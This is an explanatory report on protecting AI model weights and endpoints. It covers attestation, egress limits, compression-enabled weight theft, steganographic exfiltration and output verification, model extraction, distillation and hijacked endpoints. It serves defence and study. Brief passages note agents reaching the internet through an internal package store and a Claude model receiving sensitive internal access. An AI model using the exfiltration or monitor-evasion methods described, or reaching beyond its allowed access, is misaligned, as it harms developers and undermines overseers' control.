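Confidential computing reduces the number of people and programs that a company has to trust while its model is running. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program inside.

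Before sending a key to such a machine, the company needs evidence that the enclave is genuine and is running the right program. Attestation supplies it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a loader, a small program that will decrypt and run the model. Auditors check that it doesn't leak the weights.
2. The engineers measure the finished loader by computing its cryptographic hash, and they register the hash with the key service as an approved value.
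3. When the server starts, its security hardware measures the start-up software, the operating system and the loader.
4. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the loader has the private key that decrypts it.
5. The hardware puts the measurements and the public key into an attestation document and signs it.
6. The key service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the approved values. If anything differs, it refuses to release the key.
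7. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it. Someone who intercepts the message can't use it.
8. The loader decrypts the weights inside the enclave and begins to answer requests.

If someone at the cloud company altered the loader to save a copy of the bank's weights, the loader's hash would change and the key service would refuse the request. The auditors also need to know that the program they read is the one the engineers measured. One solution is a reproducible build, in which several parties independently build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical.

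Large models run mainly on accelerators, which are separate from the main processor. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected area, so the weights can stay encrypted while they travel between the two chips. If an accelerator lacks this feature, a company can still attach it to the main processor's enclave, but the weights then travel between the chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this arrangement is not completely secure.

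The company must also decide where to keep the key. A cloud provider's key service is the easiest option, but anyone who takes over the company's administrator account there can change the key's access rules and decrypt the weights. A company that runs its own key server avoids that risk but has to build the server securely and connect it to the cloud.

The strictest option is to generate the key inside the enclave and keep it there, so that no employee can hand it over. RAND requires this at SL4. This is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage, and a key held only in memory disappears when the machine stops. At SL5, RAND also forbids any other way to recover the key, so a company could presumably lose access to its own weights.

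### What attestation cannot rule out

Physical attacks are a serious threat because someone with access to the machine may be able to read its memory chips or infer secrets from signals such as its power use. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues found in March 2026 that makers of commercial AI accelerators excluded physical attacks from their threat models. RAND's SL4 requires protection against them, so a company can't reach that level just by buying a chip with a confidential-computing feature. It also needs guards, locked racks and a record of everyone who goes near the machines.

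The company also depends on its suppliers. If an attacker steals the manufacturer's signing key, they can forge an attestation document for any machine. An attacker who compromises the computers where engineers build the loader may get malicious code approved along with the legitimate code. Guo and Tomlinson also warn about baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators control servers remotely. These controllers run beneath the operating system, so malware on them can survive a complete reinstallation of it.

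Chip design also creates a problem that AI developers can't fix alone. According to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on an enclave in the main processor both to protect memory and to check code. If that enclave fails, the accelerator's protection may fail too. Changing a chip takes years, so developers have to ask manufacturers for new features long before they need them.

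Even authorised code can expose the weights, because attestation identifies the running program but can't establish that it is safe. A mistake in how the loader reads a user's request could let an attacker take control of the loader from inside the enclave. If the company replaces a faulty loader but forgets to remove the old hash from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version and receive the key. An attacker may also combine several individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks weights. Researchers have proposed having the accelerator verify the order of its tasks, or allowing only combinations of operations checked in advance.

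Confidential computing is still a reasonable choice despite these problems. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step, though they did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. By June 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold versions of it. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic also support it, but their support is not fully independent of RAND's, because Pattern Labs' chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.

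In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a set of rules and software designed to protect weights that a developer sends to customers. It keeps the weights encrypted until attestation shows that the customer's machines meet conditions the developer has approved. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the key service issues a single-use challenge, so nobody can reuse old attestation evidence.

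The public demonstration runs in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 automated checks test only the protocol's logic, not the verification of real accelerators. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Pogorelec notes that even on real hardware, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or one that an attacker has extracted from the chip.

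### Three efforts from 2026

RAND's 2024 lists cover threats and suitable protective measures, but an engineer couldn't build a data centre from them. Three publications from 2026 go further in different ways.

| | SL5 Task Force standard | RAND's secure inference data centres | NIST SP 800-239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Training, research and internal use of the most sensitive models, including buildings, chips, staff and suppliers | Running trained models for a few high-stakes purposes | The computing environment of AI data centres in general |
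| Status | Preliminary draft, version 0.1, March | Research report, August | Initial public draft, July; comments closed on 25 September |
| Built or tested | Prototypes planned | Uses proven technologies, but the whole design still needs prototyping | A threat analysis with basic recommendations |

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore focuses on work that takes years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and developing a vetting programme. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model will not be able to do any of this quickly.

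The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is a group of machines, unlike the enclaves inside a processor. Only signed code that has passed testing may run there, and researchers can't work interactively. Experiments designed by AI models would run in confined environments elsewhere on the closed network.

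Each weight enclave must occupy a single site, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. The task force accepts that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Yet Guo and Tomlinson describe training across sites as a way to overcome limits on space, power and cooling, and cite Microsoft's network of dedicated fibre-optic cables between data centres. The task force lists the safety of encrypted links between enclaves as an open question. If such links can't be made safe enough against a state, developers may have to choose between SL5 and the largest training runs.

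The draft's contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that it takes account of how developers work, though the contributors may not endorse every requirement. The group also intends to produce working prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers a narrower task, running a model after training. The design partitions the system so that a break-in to one part doesn't give access to the others. It connects the parts with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components meet their specifications. A useful model has to send out answers, so at least one path must lead out of the system, and a diode can't distinguish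 answers from pieces of the weights on that path.

RAND says organisations can build these centres today with proven technologies. In 2024 it said SL5 was not yet possible. The two statements are compatible because the new design gives up much of what a commercial service needs. Its connections are limited, its software is fixed and few people may enter. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Faults often appear where components meet, even when each component is proven, so RAND's claim needs to be tested with a working prototype and a red team.

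SP 800-239 is the broadest and least demanding of the three. Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre's computing environment into zones for access, management, computing and storage, and describe the threats to each. For example, an accelerator may not clear its memory properly after a job, so the next customer could read what remains. They recommend zero trust, secure hardware, close monitoring of the gateway through which users reach models, and human approval before a model goes into service. SP 800-239 excludes buildings, power and cooling systems, and personnel, which NIST plans to cover separately.

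The draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts, so a final version could eventually become one too. The three efforts may converge. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on its own draft, the SL5 standard and a separate RAND standard for SL3 in the same session of a July workshop.

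### Testing with a decoy

A red team can test many of these controls without touching the real weights. RAND's SL3 includes honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when someone opens them, and SL4 adds automated and manual attempts to take weights out. The bank's earlier exercise used a dummy file to check whether a contractor could reach the weight folder. A more realistic decoy can also test the later stages of an attack.

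The decoy should have the same size and format as the real model but contain random numbers. Software could compress a file of zeros to almost nothing, so such a file might get past a limit that would stop the real weights. A random model with the right structure will load and run, although it produces gibberish, so testers can follow it into a server's memory. Testers should record hashes of many small sections so they can recognise a fragment later. The decoy also needs the same permissions, backup schedule and key rules as the real file, but its own key.

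| Control | What the testers try | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying | Copy the decoy to a test laptop with a researcher's login | The copy succeeds, or nobody receives an alert |
| Restricted interface | Recover some of the decoy's numbers through the approved functions | The recovered numbers match the decoy |
| Two-person approval | Request and approve a full copy from one person's accounts | The system makes the copy |
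| Attestation | Start a loader with one harmless change, then a retired version | The key service releases the decoy's key |
| Backups | Search backups and old servers a week later | An unencrypted copy turns up |
| Outgoing connections | Send the decoy to an outside account that the company owns | Any recognisable part arrives |

The staff who watch for alerts shouldn't know when the test will happen, but someone in charge must, so that the company doesn't report the test to the police as a theft or shut down a service that customers need. If an AI agent carries out the test, it needs the same containment as any other agent with permission to attack.

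A company should repeat the automated parts of its red-team tests whenever it changes its permissions, loader or rules for encryption keys. Passing these tests is little evidence that the weights are safe from a state that can tamper with chips before delivery.

Afterwards, the testers should delete every copy of the decoy and check that none remains. This can be the most revealing part of the exercise, because a company that can't account for every copy of a file it has marked probably can't account for every copy of its weights.

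## Can limits on outgoing data stop weight theft?

An intruder who has reached a readable copy of the weights still has to get it out. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. This is useful because weights are very large and the text a model sends to its users is small. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, so a million users who each receive that much a day get about 30 gigabytes a day in total. The weights of a leading model can take up several thousand gigabytes. A company can therefore set the limit close to what its customers need, so that a thief must either take the weights slowly or exceed the limit and set off an alarm.

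A limit can't stop a theft that nobody ever notices. It gives the defenders time, and the amount of time is easy to estimate:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

days needed = size ÷ the daily volume the thief can use unnoticed

The weights of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, occupy 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed needs 200 days to steal them. If the thief can first shrink the file to an eighth of its size, the theft takes 25 days.

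The 10 gigabytes in this example is only part of the limit. Replies to customers use most of the allowance, and the thief has only what is left over or what they can hide among the replies. A service that also sends images, speech or video needs a much higher limit, which gives a thief more room.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced egress controls in May 2025, among more than 100 new security measures for its model Claude Opus 4. These limits let security systems block outgoing data when its volume looks unusual. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than the other measures, many of which follow established practice. In its announcement, Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they evidently weren't that low yet. Setting them had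 already been useful because it required staff to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 listed egress controls first among ten notable protections for its "multi-terabyte" weights. The company did not expect these protections to stop a state with novel attack methods, or an insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. According to a security blogger's account, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report kept the same ten protections but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether egress controls have a known weakness. Anthropic's public descriptions also don't give the size of the limit, so nobody outside the company can do the division above for Claude.

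At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This block complements a cap on outgoing data, which limits the volume sent through approved exits but not through unapproved ones.

In 2025, Anthropic described egress limits as a step towards isolated networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. Its latest statement, a 19 October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, is more optimistic. The company has built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It did not do corresponding work on physical security.

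### How far a thief can shrink the file

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, commonly to a half or a quarter of their original size. They don't compress them further partly because the compressed model has to answer quickly. A thief can accept a file that takes a lot of computing to restore, as long as it is small enough to send out despite the limit.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed models by replacing their weights with much coarser approximations, then rebuilt the models and fine-tuned them to recover lost performance. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter. The restored model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by only 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15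 is closer to 14-fold.

The repair took about a billion tokens of training text, roughly 0.01% of the original model's training data. Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, and it did no better than guessing. The restored model's ability therefore came from the compressed file, and a thief would save nearly all the cost of the original training.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B, compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter, scored only 48.5% on MMLU, though a leading conventional method scored 34.0%. It had received a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, so a thief who trained it for longer might do better. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is a much less direct test than asking a rebuilt model questions.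 Larger models did seem easier to compress, so growth in file size may not keep a limit effective.

Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance that a thief finishes before anyone notices. If defenders have a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. For the invented 2-terabyte model and 10 gigabytes a day, this gives:

| Compression | Days needed | Thief succeeds if p is 1% | Thief succeeds if p is 10% |
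|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 13% | Almost never |
| 4-fold | 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 8-fold | 25 | 78% | 7% |
| 16-fold | 12.5 | 88% | 27% |
| 160-fold | 1.25 | 99% | 88% |

The fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification. Monitoring software that can't recognise the theft on the first day may not recognise it on the hundredth, in which case the extra days add much less to the chance of detection than the table shows. The same problem arises when a red team sends 300 versions of one attack to a single filter.

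Given this evidence, a developer should plan for at least 16-fold compression. For the theft to still take 200 days, the developer would have to cut the thief's usable volume from 10 gigabytes a day to 625 megabytes. Judging by the table, better detection also helps a great deal.

Brown and colleagues studied three defences that involve the model itself. A developer can make the weights harder to compress, keep changing the system so that a thief struggles to collect a complete copy, or add a hidden watermark that identifies the weights after a theft. The researchers prefer the watermark because it is cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark would help a developer sue a company that sold a stolen model, but it would do little to stop a state from running one in secret.

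### Checking that replies contain nothing extra

A company that sells access to a model can't block the model's outgoing replies. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in replies that read normally, a technique called steganography. If the intruder is careful, filters that look for strange text will miss the hidden data.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model's choice of words is largely reproducible. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A separate, trusted server that has the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the model should have produced. An intruder has to change some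 of those choices to hide data in the output.

Honest servers also produce occasional mismatches, because small rounding differences between chips can change which token the model picks when the choice is close. The checker has to tolerate these mismatches, so a thief can hide a little data among them. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token would be on an honest server and calculate how much information could still get through.

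The tests covered four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method left less than 0.5% of the replies' capacity to carry hidden data, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. In one example, a thief who could otherwise take a 1-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1% for this result, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. Over a million honest checks, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A security team could investigate 100 false alarms, but would probably start ignoring alarms if there were 10,000.

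Compression cancels much of the gain. If the thief can shrink the file 16-fold, a 200-day theft takes 12.5 days. That may still be long enough, because the checker also makes a thief who speeds up more likely to be detected. Rinberg and colleagues add that a very slow theft may not be worthwhile, since the model could be obsolete before the thief has the whole file.

Checking replies is also faster than generating them, typically by three to ten times, because a model has to write one token at a time but can process existing text all at once. The trusted server can check replies on isolated hardware without delaying users. The method fails if an intruder takes over the trusted server too.

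By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun to sign all its internal token traffic cryptographically, which revealed one very rare and harmless fault. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the original purpose was to catch attackers who alter a model after training. Anthropic's update doesn't include the prototype's error rate or the amount of hidden data that could get past it, so the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B can't be assumed to apply to Claude.

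### Making room for a lower limit

Compression can also help the defender. If legitimate replies take up less space, the company can lower its egress limit without turning customers away. Servers inside the protected network would compress each reply, and a smaller model outside would restore it before it reached the user.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to compress text. The first preserves every word. A language model predicts the text, and the software uses fewer bits for words to which the model assigns a high probability. Ordinary compression software reduces text to about a third of its size, while earlier methods based on language models reached about a tenth on text such as Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues added small components trained on particular subjects, which roughly halved the compressed size compared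 with the same base model alone.

In the second method, the model rewrites its reply more briefly before compressing it, which reduces it to about 3% of its original size. The wording changes, but in tests on mathematics and coding problems, choosing more compressible answers did not reduce accuracy.

The third method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A stronger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the protected network. The questions don't need to be sent to Opus, because an identical copy of Haiku can run on Opus's side and reproduce them.

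On problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, this method corrected 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from giving Haiku a second chance, however. Rinberg and colleagues showed this by having Haiku answer its own questions:

| Benchmark | Problems | Corrected with Haiku's answers | Corrected with Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
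| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The headline figure of 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku solved 67% of them without help. Across all the benchmarks, Opus's answers added at most about nine percentage points and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

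The first two methods look much more practical. Suppose compression shrank the million users' 30 gigabytes of daily text to a tenth of its size, and the company cut its limit to match. A thief who could still use a third of the limit would be able to send out 1 gigabyte a day instead of 10. Stealing the 2-terabyte model would take 2,000 days, or 125 days if the thief compressed it 16-fold. The company would have to pay for the extra computing, and its limit would still have to leave room for replies that don't compress well.

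### Exits, insiders and alarms

All these estimates depend on the company having accounted for every route by which data can leave. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude a thief who can plug in a storage device, but 2 terabytes fits on a portable disk. Limiting the data that leaves the servers that answer customers also doesn't protect a backup stored elsewhere.

Links between data centres are harder to secure, because companies have legitimate reasons to send complete copies of the weights across them, so a large transfer looks normal. The company should approve each copy and also limit outgoing data at the outer edge of every site. It also has to watch for unintended exits. OpenAI's package store was meant to be an internal service, but agents used it to reach the internet.

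The limit has to cover the total from all machines. If 10,000 servers each leaked a different piece of the hypothetical model, each would need to send only 200 megabytes. A limit of 1 gigabyte per server would let the whole model out in a few hours.

The count is further complicated because Claude runs on services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic has promised to resist corporate espionage teams, which would include any at those three companies. Anthropic's limit may not restrict a provider's staff who control the underlying network. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects attackers to have more places to target as it adds computing from providers whose security varies.

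A limit is also a setting that somebody can change. If one administrator can raise it or add an exception, a thief needs only that person's account. The company should require a second person to approve any increase, and keep the record of changes where neither can edit it. Exceptions also accumulate for innocent reasons, and Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls among its remaining tasks in 2025. Automated tests can help, such as one Anthropic described in an April 2026 document, which checks whether traffic is actually blocked between machines that shouldn't be able to exchange it. These precautions should apply to AI agents as well as staff, since Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes received fairly sensitive internal access.

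Finally, somebody has to act on the alarm. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert, and a thief who compressed the weights 16-fold could steal them in less than two weeks. It is safest if the system cuts the connection automatically and people decide when to restore it. False alarms will sometimes interrupt service, and managers who have lost customers as a result will be tempted to raise the limit. They should agree in advance how much disruption they will accept.

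When a red team tries to send its decoy file out, it should record how much of the file arrives before an alarm sounds and how much more arrives before the connection closes. The second amount is often the one that needs reducing, because data keeps leaving while people decide whether the alarm is real.

### Small models and research ideas

Egress limits protect only large files. If the bank's support assistant has 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, its weights occupy 16 gigabytes, and the thief, sending out 10 gigabytes a day, could steal them in less than two days. With fourfold compression, the theft would take less than ten hours. The bank could set a much lower limit, since its assistant sends only short text replies, but it would do better to focus on restricting who can open the folder.

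Encryption keys are smaller still, usually a few dozen bytes, so a limit won't stop a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights from sending out the key.

Research ideas are the hardest to contain in this way. The code for a new training method might be 10 megabytes, which the same thief could send in about a minute and a half. An employee can also remember the central idea without sending any data. Anthropic considered a separate project to identify its most valuable research ideas and give them extra protection, but chose other projects first. A limit also doesn't stop a customer from training another model on the answers the service is supposed to send.

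## How can model endpoints be protected against copying and abuse?

A developer can't protect a model endpoint by disconnecting it, because customers pay for its answers. Attackers can abuse the endpoint in four ways without accessing the stored weights.

| Problem | What the attacker gains | Why securing the weights file doesn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Some of the model's parameters, or facts about its design | The attacker calculates them from the replies |
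| Distillation | Another model with some of the same abilities | The replies themselves are the training data |
| Hijacking | Use of the model at the owner's expense | A stolen key or an unprotected server gives the attacker a customer's access |
| Harmful use by paying customers | Help with fraud, hacking or violence | The customer has permission to use the model |

The developer has to know which problem it faces, because cancelling a stolen key, for example, stops a thief but not a competitor with a paid subscription.

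### Recovering parameters from replies

A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If g(p) is the internal list for a prompt p, and W is the layer's table of weights, the scores are

W × g(p).

The internal list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the smallest LLaMA model, the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The 32,000 scores can't vary independently, because every set of scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns of W. Someone who sees the full scores for enough prompts can find the length of the internal list by counting the independent patterns among them. They can then use linear algebra to recover W, apart from an unknown transformation.

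Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this with OpenAI's permission to models the company was selling. They recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo they found only the length of the internal list, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not try.

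That layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it would hold about 131 million of 7 billion weights, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because the calculations there are not linear.

The attack relied on an option that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. It was about ten times cheaper when customers could also see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. After a private warning, OpenAI and Google changed their endpoints to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing such options also hurts honest developers, who use them to keep a model's output within a required format.

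Later research has not extended the theft of one layer to a whole model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described attacks on large language models as taking isolated components, and its own theory concerns much simpler models. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered reasoning text that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had hidden from users, but not the models' weights. On the public evidence, distillation is a greater threat to developers than the extraction of weights through an endpoint.

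### How a student model learns from answers

In distillation, a developer collects prompts that call for the skill it wants, sends them to a strong "teacher" model and saves the answers. The developer discards the poor answers and trains a "student" model to make the remaining ones more probable. It then tests the student and collects more answers where the student is weak.

The student model doesn't need the teacher model's weights, because very different sets of weights can produce similar behaviour. The student can usually already use language well from its own earlier training. A worked solution to a mathematics problem shows it which steps to take, and after thousands of examples it can apply similar steps to problems the teacher never answered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that the result depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains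 and how much computing power it has. Because the copier chooses which answers to collect, the student may learn the teacher's coding skills but few of its refusals.

People who copy a model especially want the reasoning it writes before its final answer, so companies usually hide that reasoning or show only a summary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overrated such defences by testing too early the "student" model that is trained on the copied outputs. A serious competitor would train the student further with reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error.

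In their experiments with small models, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone. Distillation increased the range of problems a student model could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to succeed on the first attempt. Students trained on reasoning that the researchers had reconstructed from summaries eventually improved about as much as students trained on the full reasoning. The researchers tested the combined training only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on a leading model is uncertain.

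### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies allege that the extraction took millions of requests and began in late 2024 or earlier. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

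Many of the requests allegedly went through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from and so get around the American companies' ban on customers in China. The agencies recommend three measures:

- Look for suspicious use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum.
- Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that they are worth less as training data.
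- Share information between model developers, cloud companies and resellers, because each sees only part of a campaign.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the agencies mostly list the models the companies allegedly queried and the skills they allegedly copied, without explaining how they traced the requests. Some details are also odd. The agencies say DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a permissive licence.

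Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives more of the reasoning behind similar accusations. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six firms: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It traced them through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. This is persuasive evidence of coordination, though Anthropic competes with these firms and has not published the underlying records.

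### A standard technique, and a disputed one

eSecurity Planet reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. That description is correct. The US agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over whose models' answers a company may use and how it gets them.

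Distillation is not in itself illegal, but using Claude's answers to train a competing model breaks Anthropic's terms of use, which are a contract. A customer who breaks them can lose their account and may face a civil lawsuit, although an American company could struggle to enforce a judgment in China. Opening accounts under false names or using stolen API keys may be illegal, whatever the person does with the answers.

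It is also unclear how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. The US agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called theft through distillation "part of the reason" for their rapid progress, according to Just Security. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as uneven. Distillation can greatly help a laboratory that lacks its own methods for training a particular skill, but most of it consists of using a model to clean and refine existing data.

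The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues fit the more moderate view. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every comparison, so a company that only copied answers would probably fall behind one that also trained well. The volume of copied text doesn't settle how much copying helps. Judging by Brown and colleagues' repair training, even several billion tokens would be a tiny share of a large model's training data. If those tokens made a large difference, it was because models learn much more per token from a strong model's answers than from ordinary text.

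### Exposed servers and stolen keys

Hijackers want to use a model rather than copy it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case that researchers at the security company Symantec had uncovered by October. The researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers found it and sent it the complete instructions for an automated hacking agent, expecting a real model to carry them out.

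The attackers instructed the model to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. The owner of a hijacked model would have paid for this, while the attackers stayed anonymous and avoided having their own accounts banned. The decoy recorded the instructions without following them, so the case shows how the attackers worked but not how many victims they had.

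The failures they were looking for are basic ones:

- Some model servers accept requests from anyone unless the owner changes the default settings.
- Staff set up test systems in a hurry and leave them open to the internet.
- A gateway forwards strangers' requests to the company's paid AI account.
- A server that connects a model to its tools is open to outsiders.

Most of these systems use the same interface, so one scanning program can find them. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files, which often contain keys. An owner should therefore assume somebody will find an open server, even if nobody has published its address.

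Keys also leak through the hidden reasoning in records of AI sessions. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 182 credentials, including keys and passwords, from the hidden reasoning in records that developers had posted publicly. The developers could not have removed them by reading through the records, because the reasoning was encrypted.

Requiring a login and keeping the server off the public internet would prevent most of this with little effort. Short-lived keys help if a key still leaks, because one found in an old file will already have expired. However, the customer's software has to keep renewing the key, and it stops working if the renewal service fails.

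A spending limit caps the bill if a key is stolen, but a hard limit also lets the thief cut off the service by reaching it. If the invented bank ran its assistant on a rented model with a limit of £500 a day, a thief could use that up early in the day and leave customers without the assistant. The bank should give each application its own key and limit, and alert staff well before the limit is reached. Distillation is a smaller concern for the bank, because anyone can download the open-weight model it built the assistant on.

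### A limit spread over 1,000 accounts

Rate limits restrict how many requests an account can make in a given time. Suppose a developer allows each account 1,000 requests a day, and a competitor wants 10 million answers, somewhat fewer than Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. Collecting them through one account would take 27 years. But if the competitor opens 1,000 accounts and sends 500 requests a day from each, every account stays under the limit and looks like a fairly busy customer.

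| Situation | Requests a day | Days to collect 10 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| One account at the limit | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 accounts at half the limit | 500,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 accounts, after the developer cuts everyone's limit to 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 accounts, 900 of which the developer links and limits as one customer | 101,000 | 99 |
| 1,000 accounts, all linked and limited as one customer | 1,000 | 10,000 |

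In the last three rows, the competitor uses every account to its limit. Cutting everyone's limit to a tenth causes almost the same delay as linking 900 of the accounts, but the cut also restricts every honest customer who needs more than 100 requests a day. Linking is better, although the remaining 100 accounts still matter a great deal. The competitor can also replace the accounts it loses. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so 1,000 accounts is a modest number.

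A developer can link accounts by looking for shared payment methods, synchronised activity and many similar prompts about one narrow skill. Each request may look harmless until the developer compares it with the others. Javaheri and colleagues also think defences that examine requests in batches could work better than those that treat each answer separately.

This method works less well when the traffic comes from real users. Lawfare reports that transfer stations also serve students, professors and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70–90% less than the official price. Some resellers keep prices low partly by selling records of these customers' conversations to model developers. The conversations come from thousands of people asking different questions, so they lack the repetition that detectors look for. Banning the reseller's accounts would interrupt this supply of data for a while, but it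 would also cut off customers who didn't know their questions were becoming training data.

### Making the answers less useful

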